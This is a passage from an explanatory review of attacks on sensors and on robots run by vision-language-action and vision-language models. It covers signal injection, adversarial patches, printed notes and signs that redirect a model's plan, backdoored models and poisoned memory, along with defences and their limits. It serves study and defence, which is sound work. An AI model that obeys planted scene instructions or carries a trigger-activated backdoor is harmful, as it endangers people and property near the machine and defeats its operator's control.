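At the target level of 3 m, the transducer produces 30 mV, the amplifier raises this to 3 V, and the controller receives the number 3.00.

An unwanted signal can get in at several of these stages. Sound can shake the transducer, light can heat it, and the wires between the parts can act as antennas for radio waves. Each later stage processes whatever arrives, because nothing about a voltage shows where it came from. The wire just before the amplifier is an attacker's best target, because the amplifier enlarges the unwanted signal along with the real one. If interference lowers the voltage there by 10 mV, the reading drops by 1 m, whereas the same 10 mV after the amplifier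 would change the reading by 1 cm.

Interference usually oscillates much faster than the quantity being measured, so the filter should remove it, but imperfections in the components let some of it through in a different form. An ideal amplifier's output is proportional to its input *v*, but a real one adds a small term *cv*². An oscillation *v* = *A* cos ω*t* averages to zero, but its square averages to *A*²/2, so the amplifier produces a constant offset of *cA*²/2 that no later filter can separate from the water measurement. A signal strong enough to push the amplifier to its limit can also leave an offset or hide the real signal. The filter weakens signals gradually as their frequency rises, so some fast interference can remain, and the digitiser can turn it into an apparently slow signal. If the digitiser samples ten times a second, an oscillation that repeats nine times a second gives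 the same samples as one that repeats once a second.

### The formal model

Yan and colleagues wrote these effects down in notation that sensor engineers already use. Each part *i* of the sensor is a function *f*ᵢ that turns an input *x*ᵢ and some noise *n*ᵢ into the input of the next part:

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *n*ᵢ).

Chained together, the parts give the reading *y* = *f*(*x*₁, **n**), where *x*₁ is the physical quantity and **n** lists the noise at every part. An attack adds a deliberate term to the noise:

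*y* = *f*(*x*₁, **n** + **a′**), with *a′*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ).

Here *a*ᵢ is the signal that the attacker sends towards part *i*, and *h*ᵢ describes how much of it the part picks up by accident. For the tank, with ordinary noise ignored and *a′* in volts just before the amplifier,

*y* = 100 × (0.01*x*₁ + *a′*) = *x*₁ + 100*a′*.

If *a′* is −0.01, the reading is always 1 m too low. The controller, working as designed, adds water until the reading is 3 m, which happens when the true level is 4 m, the height of the rim.

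In this model, the signal an attacker needs depends on the reading they want, what they know about the sensor and, for precise control, their own measurement of the true quantity. An attacker who doesn't know the tank's level can shift the reading but can't set it to exactly 2.5 m, so disturbing a sensor is easier than controlling it. Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen (2019) make a similar distinction in *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks*. They define three levels of security (existential, selective and universal) and consider attackers whose aims range from disrupting a reading to injecting a precise waveform. Their algorithm lets a circuit designer calculate a system's level, and they tried it with measurements from a smartphone's microphone.

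Yan and colleagues hoped their model would predict attacks as well as describe them. They showed that an engineer could have derived two known attacks by recombining the steps of earlier ones, though such derivations are easier in hindsight. They also predicted that sound could disturb magnetometers, the sensors in an electronic compass. Five years later, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) still listed this as an unexplored possibility in another survey titled *SoK*.

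Their survey gives a reason to expect more such routes. It sorts physical signals into seven forms, including sound, light and heat, and looks for any chain of conversions that ends in a voltage. Manufacturers' datasheets typically leave out unintended conversions, and designers can't remove them all because some come from the properties of the materials.

### Experiments up to 2024

Xiao and colleagues also graded published attacks by the distance they reached and by the cost and size of the equipment.

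| Signal and target | Distance reached | Typical equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Sound against motion sensors | Up to 7.7 m | Audio amplifier and speaker, often too bulky to carry |
| Ultrasound against microphones | Up to about 20 m | Mostly under $1,000; portable at shorter range |
| Laser light against microphones | Up to 25 m | $1,000 to $5,000; on a tripod at long range |
| Laser light against cameras and other optical sensors | Over 10 m | Can be hand-held and under $100, but hard to aim from afar |
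| Radio waves against sensors and their wiring | Usually 1 m or less | Often over $10,000 and bulky |

Motion sensors in drones and phones contain tiny moving structures that resonate when sound of the right pitch reaches them. In 2015, Son and colleagues used this to disrupt drones, making their gyroscopes give seemingly random readings. Yan and colleagues recount how Trippel and colleagues went from disruption to control. Trippel's team steered a toy car that was controlled by tilting a phone, by playing sound at the phone while it lay still.

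Light shone on a microphone heats the thin membrane inside and makes it move, and the microphone converts that movement into a voltage. If a laser's brightness follows the waveform of a recorded voice command, the microphone outputs the command as if someone in the room had spoken it.

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. An attacker who sends pulses back at the right moment can make the lidar register points where there is no object. These pulses are a physical entry point, although Xiao and colleagues do not class them as out-of-band because the sensor is built to receive that kind of light. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a later attack in which researchers deceived systems that combine lidar and camera data by keeping the false lidar data consistent with the camera image.

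The range of a radio attack depends strongly on the target's surroundings. In *Ghost Talk* (2013), Foo Kune and colleagues used radio signals to inject false audio into consumer devices from 1 to 2 m away. From similar distances in open air, they could stop a heart implant from pacing or make one deliver a shock. When they placed the implants in salt water, which resembles the human body more closely, the range fell to about 5 cm.

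A false sensor reading doesn't always make a machine move wrongly. According to Xiao and colleagues, flight controllers tolerate most of the rapid oscillation that sound causes in a gyroscope, because they already have to handle gusts and vibration. A slow error does more damage because it accumulates. A gyroscope measures how fast a machine is turning, and the controller adds up these measurements to find the machine's heading, so a constant error of 1 degree per second puts the heading off by 60 degrees after a minute.

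### Tests on vision-language-action models

Most of these experiments targeted a single sensor, and many predate robots with learned controllers. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested eight known sensor attacks on four VLAs, six on cameras and two on microphones. They assumed the attacker knew nothing about the model's training data, architecture or parameters.

They first simulated the effects of each attack on four sets of manipulation tasks, using three strengths for the camera attacks and a single setting for the voice attacks. They then aimed real lasers, projectors, ultrasound and radio interference at a robot arm with two cameras and a microphone. The arm tried to pick up and place a block ten times for each combination of model and attack. In the table, the percentages are simulator success rates, averaged here over the four task sets, with camera attacks at the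 strong setting. The second figure is the number of successes on the real arm.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%; 5/10 | 97%; 8/10 | 94%; 10/10 | 86%; 10/10 |
| Laser dazzles the camera | 0%; 0/10 | 48%; 0/10 | 53%; 0/10 | 61%; 0/10 |
| Projector adds a pattern | 39%; 0/10 | 93%; 1/10 | 91%; 1/10 | 84%; 0/10 |
| Radio adds coloured stripes | 46%; 0/10 | 96%; 0/10 | 93%; 6/10 | 84%; 0/10 |
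| Radio cuts out part of the image | 2%; 0/10 | 66%; 0/10 | 76%; 0/10 | 76%; 0/10 |
| Laser adds coloured stripes | 6%; 0/10 | 83%; 0/10 | 76%; 3/10 | 78%; 0/10 |
| Ultrasound blurs the image | 0%; 0/10 | 45%; 0/10 | 61%; 1/10 | 68%; 0/10 |
| Ultrasound drowns out the command | 0%; 0/10 | 62%; 7/10 | 18%; 0/10 | 38%; 3/10 |
| Inaudible signal adds a false command | 47%; 3/10 | 2%; 0/10 | 78%; 9/10 | 86%; 9/10 |

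The real robot arm succeeded in 33 of 40 undisturbed trials and in 12 of 240 trials with a camera attack. Some failures would be dangerous in a workplace. The gripper let go of objects, and the arm hit its surroundings, picked up the wrong thing or moved erratically.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the simulator and the arm agree well, but this is truer of OpenVLA, which did badly in both, than of the other three models. With the projected pattern, those three succeeded between 84% and 93% of the time in the simulator but in only 2 of 30 trials on the arm. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed and the researchers had adapted the models to the arm with just one hour of recordings, but it still suggests that a good result in simulation is weak evidence of safety. There were also few trials on the arm. Zero successes in ten trials is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level,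 with a true success rate as high as 26%.

Success rates tended to fall more on longer tasks. Under strong laser stripes in the simulator, π0's success rate fell from 97% to 94% on tasks that vary the objects' positions, but from 85% to 40% on long tasks. This fits Liu and colleagues' concern that, in robots generally, a small error changes the next observation and can grow from there.

The voice results depended on how closely a model follows language. OpenVLA-OFT has a component that lets the instruction influence how it processes images, and a false command to stay still stopped it almost every time. The two π0 models mostly carried on with the original task. That protected them here, but a robot that ignores an added order to stay still might also ignore a genuine one. Drowning out the command did the most harm when the same scene allowed several goals. When the scene suggested the task,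 OpenVLA-OFT could often do without the instruction.

### Faults in the computer and its parts

The computer that runs the model is a physical object too. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in cells, and a program that repeatedly accesses the same rows of cells can disturb neighbouring rows enough to flip a bit. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated this on an Nvidia graphics card with an attack called GPUHammer. A single flipped bit could reduce the accuracy of an image-recognition model from about 80% to below 1%.

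One bit can matter this much because computers store each of a model's weights as a number multiplied by a power of two. In a common 16-bit format, flipping one bit of the exponent can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which dominates the calculations that follow.

An attacker using GPUHammer has to run a program on the same graphics card as the model, so the attack is mainly a concern for models on shared cloud machines and less of a concern for a robot with its own computer. Nvidia advised its customers to turn on error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits but reduces speed.

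An attacker could also tamper with a sensor before the owner installs it. *SenTrojan* (2026) examines analogue components with a deliberately added weakness that a chosen physical signal later activates. The attacker can then make the false output persist, which is difficult with injected signals alone, and can compromise sensors that resist the known attacks. Such a component is hard to build because it must measure accurately until the trigger arrives and must not react to ordinary noise. An owner who tests one unit of a sensor therefore learns little about another unit from a compromised supplier.

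### What the defences achieve

Most defences leave the channel open but make it harder to use. The intensity of a signal that spreads out evenly falls with the square of the distance. If an attack works from 2 m away, a shield that lets through 1% of the signal's power forces the attacker to come within 20 cm or use 100 times the power. More power requires larger equipment, and it can injure people nearby or make an ultrasonic attack audible. A laser beam hardly spreads, so distance gives much less protection against it.

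**Shielding** comes closest to closing a channel when the shielded part needs no contact with the outside. A metal enclosure around the tank's wiring can keep out most radio interference without affecting the pressure gauge. But a microphone needs an opening for sound, and a lidar needs a window for its own light.

Designers can narrow an entry point that they cannot remove. Yan and colleagues call this *attack surface reduction*, a term software engineers also use for removing services. A lidar can accept light only from the direction it is measuring, only during the short time in which an echo could return, and only at its own wavelength. These limits block all other light, but an attacker who matches all three can still get in.

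**Filtering** removes signals that are too fast or too slow to be real measurements. It works best before the amplifier, because once the amplifier has turned an oscillation into a constant offset, a filter that passes the water-level signal also passes the offset. More linear amplifiers produce less offset, so an attacker needs more power, but they cost more.

**Randomised sampling** makes the digitiser measure at irregular moments, so an attacker can no longer exploit regular samples to turn a fast oscillation into a steady false value. The interference becomes noise, which can still disturb the reading but doesn't let the attacker control it. Sensors that emit their own signal, such as lidar, can similarly pause at random. Anything the sensor receives during a pause must come from another source, although a sufficiently fast attacker could detect the pause and stop too.

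**Plausibility checks** compare a reading with what is physically possible. The tank's level can't rise by more than 3 mm or fall by more than 2 mm per second, so a reading that drops a metre in one second is false. A patient attacker could lower the reading slowly enough to pass. If the check also uses the valve's position to predict the level, it might allow only 0.1 mm per second of unexplained drift. The attacker would then need 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) to build up an error of 1 m, and a worker who looked into the tank once an hour would probably notice. The check leaves the channel open but limits how fast an attacker can do harm through it. It suits a tank better than a camera, because no comparably simple rule predicts what the next image should show.

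A robot's developers can instead train the model to tolerate interference. Lu and colleagues did this by including attacked images in 30% of the training data. In the simulator, OpenVLA's average success rate under medium ultrasonic blur rose from almost zero to 44%. Its performance on undisturbed images fell by about 3 percentage points, and the other models lost less or nothing. When part of the image was missing, however, OpenVLA still reached only 16%. The researchers tested the retrained models on the six kinds of camera attack used in training, so the results don't show whether the models would tolerate a new kind.

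Xiao and colleagues warn that filters and shields can weaken a sensor's normal function or make it larger and more expensive. They also find existing tests inadequate. Manufacturers mainly test accuracy with the signals a sensor is meant to measure, and the standard tests for electromagnetic interference cover only certain frequency ranges, so a sensor can pass all of them and still respond to an attack.

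### How much protection distance gives

Someone who wants to remove entry points could accept all of this and still give the network priority. The tank's level sensor is almost unreachable from abroad. An attacker would have to travel to the plant, bring equipment, risk being seen and repeat the effort at the next plant, whereas someone with a stolen password can try hundreds of plants from a desk. *Sensor Security* (2022), a review of the field, includes closeness in its threat model. Many of the attacks also require knowledge of the exact sensor, although an attacker can often buy an identical one to practise on. Xiao and colleagues themselves say that researchers tend to choose conditions that favour the attack, which may make it look more practical than it is.

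This reply is largely right for a fenced plant, where the owner should close the remote login before defending against laser attacks. But distance protects a sensor only if the owner controls the space from which an attacker could reach it. That space may include a socket in another room, because interference fed into a power cable or ground line has affected sensors more than 10 m away.

An attacker may also be able to mislead a device's sensors with a signal produced by the device's own parts, which Xiao and colleagues describe as a *self-attack*. Earlier researchers, for example, had used a device's built-in speaker to play malicious audio to its microphone. An intruder who controlled the speaker over the network would not need to be nearby. Closing the network connection would then remove the physical route too.

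Distance protects a machine least when it moves among strangers. A car passes within a few metres of them, and a robot in a shop does so all day. The reachability of the robot's camera is close to 1 for any customer with suitable equipment.

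## The case that a learned model widens the opening

Out-of-band signals threaten any controller that has sensors, with or without a trained model, but some researchers argue that the model adds to the danger. A conventional controller acts on a few quantities its designers chose, while a robot run by a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks) may act on anything it sees, hears, retrieves from a database or remembers from earlier jobs.

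The water tank's controller receives a level between 0 and 4 m. If the sensor reports it to the nearest centimetre, there are only 401 possible readings, and an engineer can check the controller's response to each. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is small for a modern camera, has 150,528 brightness values with 256 settings each. The number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Engineers can test only a tiny fraction of them, and an attacker may need only one that the controller mishandles.

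Learned models can also make errors when their inputs are numbers rather than images. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that monitors a tank of sulphuric acid for anomalies. An attacker who slightly alters a flow reading could stop the model from detecting an overflow. But the attacker has to keep the false level below the tank's maximum, whereas someone altering an image faces few limits of this kind.

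*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of more than 500 papers, organised around the idea that every added capability brings new vulnerabilities. An attacker can mislead a face-recognition lock only through its sensor. A museum guide robot that holds conversations adds attacks on its reasoning, and a self-driving car adds attacks on its route planning. A robot with memory and software tools has the largest attack surface. This is a way of sorting the literature, not a measurement, but it explains why the problem grows as machines become more useful.

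Useful and hostile inputs also arrive through the same channel. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues point out in *CHAI* (2025) that self-driving cars already struggle with road workers who direct traffic by holding up signs. A car that ignored every handheld sign would be immune to false ones, but it might drive into the roadworks. Unlike closing an unused network port, closing this channel would remove a function the car needs.

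### Twelve attack surfaces

The survey by Liu and colleagues assigns each attack to the first trust boundary it compromises. The table applies their twelve surfaces to the parcel robot and shows how many of the survey's 58 attack studies and 61 defence studies cover each one.

| Group | Surface | Example at the parcel robot | Attack studies | Defence studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Model, data and supply chain | Tampered training examples | 16 | 12 |
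| Incoming information | User instructions | A malicious order from someone using the operator's channel | 15 | 8 |
| | Context and memory | A false entry in the record of past jobs | 2 | 2 |
| | Meaning of the surroundings | A note stuck to a parcel | 10 | 5 |
| | Perception and sensors | A pattern that corrupts the image | 29 | 20 |
| | World state | A forged parcel position, although the camera saw correctly | 4 | 8 |
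| Decisions | Internal reasoning | Interference with the model's intermediate steps | 12 | 10 |
| | Task plan | A changed order of work | 17 | 22 |
| | Actions, code and tools | Altered coordinates in a movement command | 29 | 46 |
| Infrastructure | Network and cloud services | A changed message from a remote model | 6 | 2 |
| | Other robots | A false report from a neighbouring robot | 4 | 4 |
| Execution | Motors and availability | A direct command that freezes the arm | 5 | 18 |

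Suppose someone sticks a note on a parcel, and a robot reads it correctly, changes its plan, sends its arm to the wrong coordinates and crushes a box. The attack surface is the meaning of the robot's surroundings, because the note was the first untrustworthy information. Liu and colleagues write an attack as ⟨*B*₀, *M*, *P*, *E*⟩, where *B*₀ is the first boundary, *M* the method, *P* the path through the system and *E* the final effect. Here the plan and the coordinates belong to *P*, and the crushed box is *E*.

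Separating the boundary from the method helps a defender choose a remedy. *Prompt injection*, for instance, plants instructions in material that a model processes. The instructions might come from a screen on the wall, a retrieved document or another robot, and each source needs a different defence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their coding involves judgement, especially for end-to-end VLAs.

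Half of the attack studies, 29 of 58, involve perception, and only two involve context and memory. A study can count under several surfaces, so the 29 do not all describe attacks that begin at a sensor. These figures count papers rather than incidents, and Liu and colleagues warn that they partly reflect the popularity of VLA research and the ease of building visual tests. The low count for context and memory may therefore reflect a lack of research rather than low risk.

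### Objects that corrupt the image

An *adversarial object* has a pattern or shape that an attacker designed to make a model misread it. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. People could still recognise the sign, but an image classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car. The classifier did not steer the car, so the experiment did not show how such an error would affect a machine's movements.

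Researchers later tried similar attacks on robots, mostly with adversarial patches. A patch is a small pattern that the attacker refines by computer until it changes the model's output. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested patches on OpenVLA, which outputs seven numbers for a robot arm at each step: three for its change of position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The model divides the range of each movement into 256 intervals, so shifting an output to the neighbouring interval barely changes the arm's movement. The researchers therefore designed patches that push the movement far from the correct one or towards a chosen target. They reported failure rates of up to 100% in simulation and 43% on a real robot.

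Later patches worked better on real arms. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports 50 trials per condition. The robot put a bottle into a pot in 72% of trials without a patch and in 12% with one. Its success rate at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another fell from 58% to 8%. The attacker in this test still needed partial access to the model and a recording of the first part of the robot's run.

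The natural-looking patches in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) also worked without access to the target model. In simulation, they made OpenVLA fail 86.0% of the time, compared with 23.5% without a patch. But a harmless patch raised the failure rate to 39.5%, so some of the damage came from putting something unfamiliar in view. The researchers also tested a printed patch on a real arm as it put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm moved to the attacker's chosen position and stayed there, resumed its task when they removed the patch, and stopped again when they put it back.

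Attacks that succeed in simulation don't always work on hardware. According to *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a real robot's smoothed movements and some mechanical redundancy partly compensate for bad decisions. The patches in that study still made a real robot fail, but the evidence is a few filmed trials.

### Signs that the robot reads correctly

A *scene instruction* is text or a symbol in the surroundings that a robot reads correctly but wrongly treats as a command. Unlike a patch, it doesn't corrupt the image, and the camera and text recognition work as intended. A better camera therefore doesn't help, and better text recognition may make things worse. Burbano and colleagues found that their signs carried over to new scenes more reliably with GPT-4o than with InternVL, an openly available model, and they attribute this to GPT-4o's better text recognition.

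Both are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. In these tests they chose a vehicle's next action or identified a target. The researchers assumed an attacker who knew the model's task and could query it but knew nothing about its parameters. They used one set of images to find effective wording and colours for the signs, then tested the signs on new images. They also tested printed signs on a small robotic vehicle that faced an obstacle and should have stopped. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

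| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looks for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car chooses its next action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

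The real-vehicle figures come from the models' answers to photographs taken with the vehicle's camera, so they measure decisions rather than collisions. In one test, GPT-4o's explanation included the possibility of a crash but cited the sign as evidence that going forward was safe. Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task as a full simulated flight. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but a sign diverted it to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs.

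Wording mattered more than appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with optimised colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with 25.5% for signs with well-chosen words in plain colours and 72.8% for signs with both optimised.

Notes written without any computer search can also work. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, put printed notes on a table beside plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. Three VLMs received a photograph of the scene and an order to put a fruit into the blue basket, and each returned a plan. The researchers combined 20 misleading notes and one harmless note with three table layouts and three wordings of the order, and ran each combination ten times per model, for 5,670 trials.

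The misleading notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never changed the destination, and misleading notes that looked like ordinary labels never succeeded. Notes presented as coming from the system, an operator or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the order's wording. Notes meant to replace the sorting rule worked only when the operator's order had stated a rule, so a more detailed order made GPT-4o and Gemini easier to mislead.

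In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that defenders must change how a model weighs such text, not just whether the model detects it. They attribute Qwen's resistance to inattention and write that it always complied when it mentioned a note. Their counts contradict this. Qwen mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2% of the roughly 1,710 failed attacks on it, or about 345 trials, and complied in 90. By those counts, it rejected nearly four in five of the notes it mentioned, a higher share than either of the other models.

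Liu and colleagues list this study as a real-robot test, but no arm moved in it. They recommend measuring plans and physical results separately, because a bad plan can still fail if the arm cannot reach the target or a collision check stops it. The study's researchers used settings that make a model give nearly the same answer each time, so the ten repeats add little to the 180 distinct attack conditions per model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may respond differently.

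A robot can't ignore every sign. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sign that reads "turn right". It might direct a car around a roadblock, belong to a nearby car park, or come from someone who wants the car to drive off a cliff, and nothing in the image proves who put it there. The seven models the researchers tested often ignored visual cues they should have used, and those with better spatial perception gave malicious signs priority over helpful safety cues.

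### How the control loop amplifies an error

Feedback normally corrects mistakes. The tank's controller adjusts the valve when the level drifts, and the parcel robot can correct its arm as long as the camera shows where the arm has gone wrong. If a patch corrupts the image, the arm makes a wrong movement, which changes the scene and perhaps the camera's view. The VLA must then choose the next movement from an image that is both corrupted and unfamiliar.

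A simple equation shows how much this matters. Let *e*ₜ be the arm's distance from its proper path after *t* steps, *d* the new error that the attack adds at each step, and *a* the factor by which the loop shrinks or enlarges the existing error. Then

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *a e*ₜ + *d*,

and an arm that starts on its path has an error of *e*ₜ = *d*(*a*ᵗ − 1)/(*a* − 1) after *t* steps.

Suppose the attack adds 1 mm per step. If *a* is 0.9, the error is just under 10 mm after 30 steps and never exceeds 10 mm. If *a* is 1.1, the error after 30 steps is 164 mm. The attack is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the loop. This invented example shows why Liu and colleagues consider the size of a change to the image a poor measure of risk. They recommend measuring how far the robot strays from its path, whether it collides with anything and what state it leaves behind.

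Some VLAs also produce several movements at a time, called an *action chunk*, so one bad image can determine a series of movements before the model uses the next image. But a loop can also recover, as the arm with the slice of bread did when the researchers removed the patch. Whether an error grows or fades depends on the task, the model and how long the attacker stays in view.

### Backdoors and poisoned memory

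An attacker who reaches the model before its owner does can prepare a failure by training in a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a trigger, such as a word or an object, later activates. Liu and colleagues classify backdoors as supply-chain attacks even when the trigger enters through the camera, because the attacker compromised the model during its development.

*BadVLA* (2025) demonstrated this on VLAs by training them to respond differently to scenes with a trigger while behaving normally everywhere else. It reported that the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the trigger was present and had little effect on ordinary tasks. An owner who tested such a model before using it would probably find nothing wrong. For example, if the trigger appears by chance in one of every 10,000 ordinary scenes, 300 test runs have only a 3% chance of including it.

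Further training on the owner's data may not remove a backdoor. Liu and colleagues describe *INFUSE*, a method for making backdoors survive such training, and *SilentDrift*, which replaces an obviously wrong action with small deviations that add up over time. They advise owners to check where the data and parameters came from, compare the model with other versions and search for triggers. These measures help, but an owner who buys a finished model may not have access to the data or parameters.

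A robot with long-term memory can acquire a similar weakness after delivery. It might store a malicious note as part of a past job and retrieve it months later, after the note itself is gone. If the robot summarises its memories, the summary may omit that the instruction came from a scrap of paper. One of the two memory studies in Liu and colleagues' collection showed that a few poisoned examples in a model's working context could produce defective plans under chosen conditions, without changing the model's parameters.

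### How the model's defences fare

**Adversarial training**, which Lu and colleagues used against camera attacks, includes attacked inputs in a model's training data. In mathematical terms, the developer looks for parameters *θ* that minimise

E[ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*) ],

where *x* is an ordinary input, *δ* is a change the attacker may make, *L* is the resulting error and E is the average over the training data. The formula assumes the worst change from a permitted set, so the protection depends on what the developers put in the set.

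An attacker who knows about a defence can look for something it doesn't cover. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed attacks for each of the 13 published defences they examined, and got past them all. Adversarial training has generally held up better than many other defences, but it gives no guarantee. It also requires access to the model's parameters, which customers of a cloud service usually lack. Developers could include false signs in the training data, but they would have to include genuine ones too, or the robot might learn to ignore both.

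**Certified patch defences** give a guarantee within stated limits. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers parts of an image with blank squares, positioned so that at least one would hide any patch of the permitted size. If the classifier gives the right answer with every pair of squares in place, no single patch of that size can change the final result. On a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, the guarantee held for 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracy on unaltered images was 83.9%.

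An attacker who knows how this defence works still can't change a certified answer with a patch that the certificate covers, but they can use a larger patch, several patches or a texture that covers a whole object. The certificate also applies only to the label for one image, whereas a robot makes a series of decisions. If a task needed ten decisions and each had an independent 62.1% chance of certification, all ten would be certified in fewer than 1% of runs. The real figure would probably be higher because successive images resemble each other. Since certifying every image still wouldn't certify the robot's movement, Liu and colleagues call for guarantees that cover whole trajectories.

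**Defences against instructions written in the scene** can be much simpler. Samarakoon and colleagues tried telling the model to ignore text in the scene, asking the same model to check its plan in a separate query, and covering all detected text before the model received the image. The table shows how often the misleading notes still worked.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
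|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering the text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text stopped every attack. This didn't affect fruit sorting, which required no reading, but the parcel robot couldn't read an address. The experiments did not include attackers who adapt to these defences, which was left for future work. An attacker might use an arrow or a picture that the text detector misses. The second check may also share the planner's weaknesses, because the same model does both jobs. Even without adaptation, two of the notes misled GPT-4o in every trial where it was told to ignore text and the operator's order stated a sorting rule.

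**Tracking source and authority** is more selective. Liu and colleagues propose that each piece of information carry a record of where it came from, when, and what it may influence. The operator's order could then set the parcel robot's task, and a label could supply an address, but a note on a parcel could not change the task or a speed limit. This should hold up better against attackers who adapt than a filter for suspicious words would, because rewording a note doesn't give it more authority.

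But an attacker can state false facts instead of giving orders. The sign that diverted the simulated drone labelled the hazardous roof as safe, rather than ordering the drone to land. Similarly, a false address label could send a parcel to the wrong place without exceeding a label's authority. An end-to-end VLA poses another difficulty, because it combines words and pixels internally and may have no separate piece of information to which a record could stay attached.

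Authentication doesn't solve this in public places. Burbano and colleagues note that it works for a fixed group of trusted people, such as a household, but no one can list in advance every road worker a car may need to obey. They argue that the robot must assess whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task.

Chang and colleagues built a defence along these lines that separates perception from the decision about what to trust. They report that it preserved more than 95% of helpful cues and let about 3% of misleading ones succeed, whereas six existing defences lost many of the helpful cues. Part of the defence is mathematically guaranteed to withstand limited changes to the image, but this doesn't establish that a newly worded sign is true. At a 3% success rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would also have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

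Most defence studies, 46 of 61, cover the interface between decisions and actions, where a monitor can block a dangerous movement whatever caused it.

### Narrowing the world instead of the model

An owner who can't make the model safe for every scene can limit the scenes it encounters. This is a serious objection to the whole argument, because the number of images a camera could record matters less if an attacker can't put anything in front of it.

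At the parcel depot, the owner could let only a few employees into the robot's fenced cell. Fixed lighting would remove shadows and make unexpected light easier to detect. Both measures make the camera harder to reach without changing the model.

Coded markers narrow the input further. A grid of 36 black or white cells has about 69 billion possible patterns, so if the depot uses only 500 of them, fewer than one random pattern in 100 million would be valid. A conventional program could read the marker and pass the controller a single number, an input more like the tank's level than a photograph. But an attacker could copy a valid marker, so the depot would still have to control who attaches markers or check each number against a list of expected parcels.

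Owners can also restrict the *operating domain*, the places and conditions in which the machine may run and the tasks it may perform. A delivery robot might work only inside one warehouse, at walking speed and with parcels from known senders. Something other than the model should enforce these limits, for example a locked gate or a separate positioning system, because an attacker who can cause errors in the model's output might also cause an error about whether the machine is still inside the domain.

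These restrictions make the systems less useful. Wang, Han and colleagues note that early robots with hand-written rules worked only in controlled settings and needed extensive reprogramming for new tasks. People turned to learned models partly to escape those limits. If an owner fixes the lighting, marks every object and allows only one task, a conventional program may do the job just as well. Under such restrictions, a robot meant to help strangers in a shop, or a car that must follow a road worker's directions, would lose much of its purpose.

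A factory can sometimes give a robot varied work while controlling who and what it encounters. The humanoids in the Mercedes-Benz trial picked up loose parts that lay differently each time, a task that suits a learned model. But the carmaker decides who enters the hall, what hangs on its walls and which suppliers deliver the parts. These controls keep out most strangers, but they don't rule out attacks by employees, suppliers or anyone who tampered with the model before it arrived. The owner of a robot on a public pavement cannot control the people it meets or the signs it passes.

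## The case for limiting what a compromised controller can do

An owner who expects that a sign or a patch will eventually mislead the model can still limit what the machine does as a result. In the rough formula for exposure, this lowers the harm without changing the attacker's reach. If an independent device keeps the water tank from overflowing, an intruder who controls the valve can interrupt the supply but can't flood the site.

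Safety engineers limited what controllers could do before computers ran plants, because they expected controllers to fail. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, extended the idea to software that is too complex to verify. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, he gives the example of a painkiller pump that a patient operates by pressing a button. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses. The same argument can apply to a learned controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, bases its runtime protection on Sha's design, because testing and verification before deployment can't guarantee that a system will meet only situations its designers anticipated.

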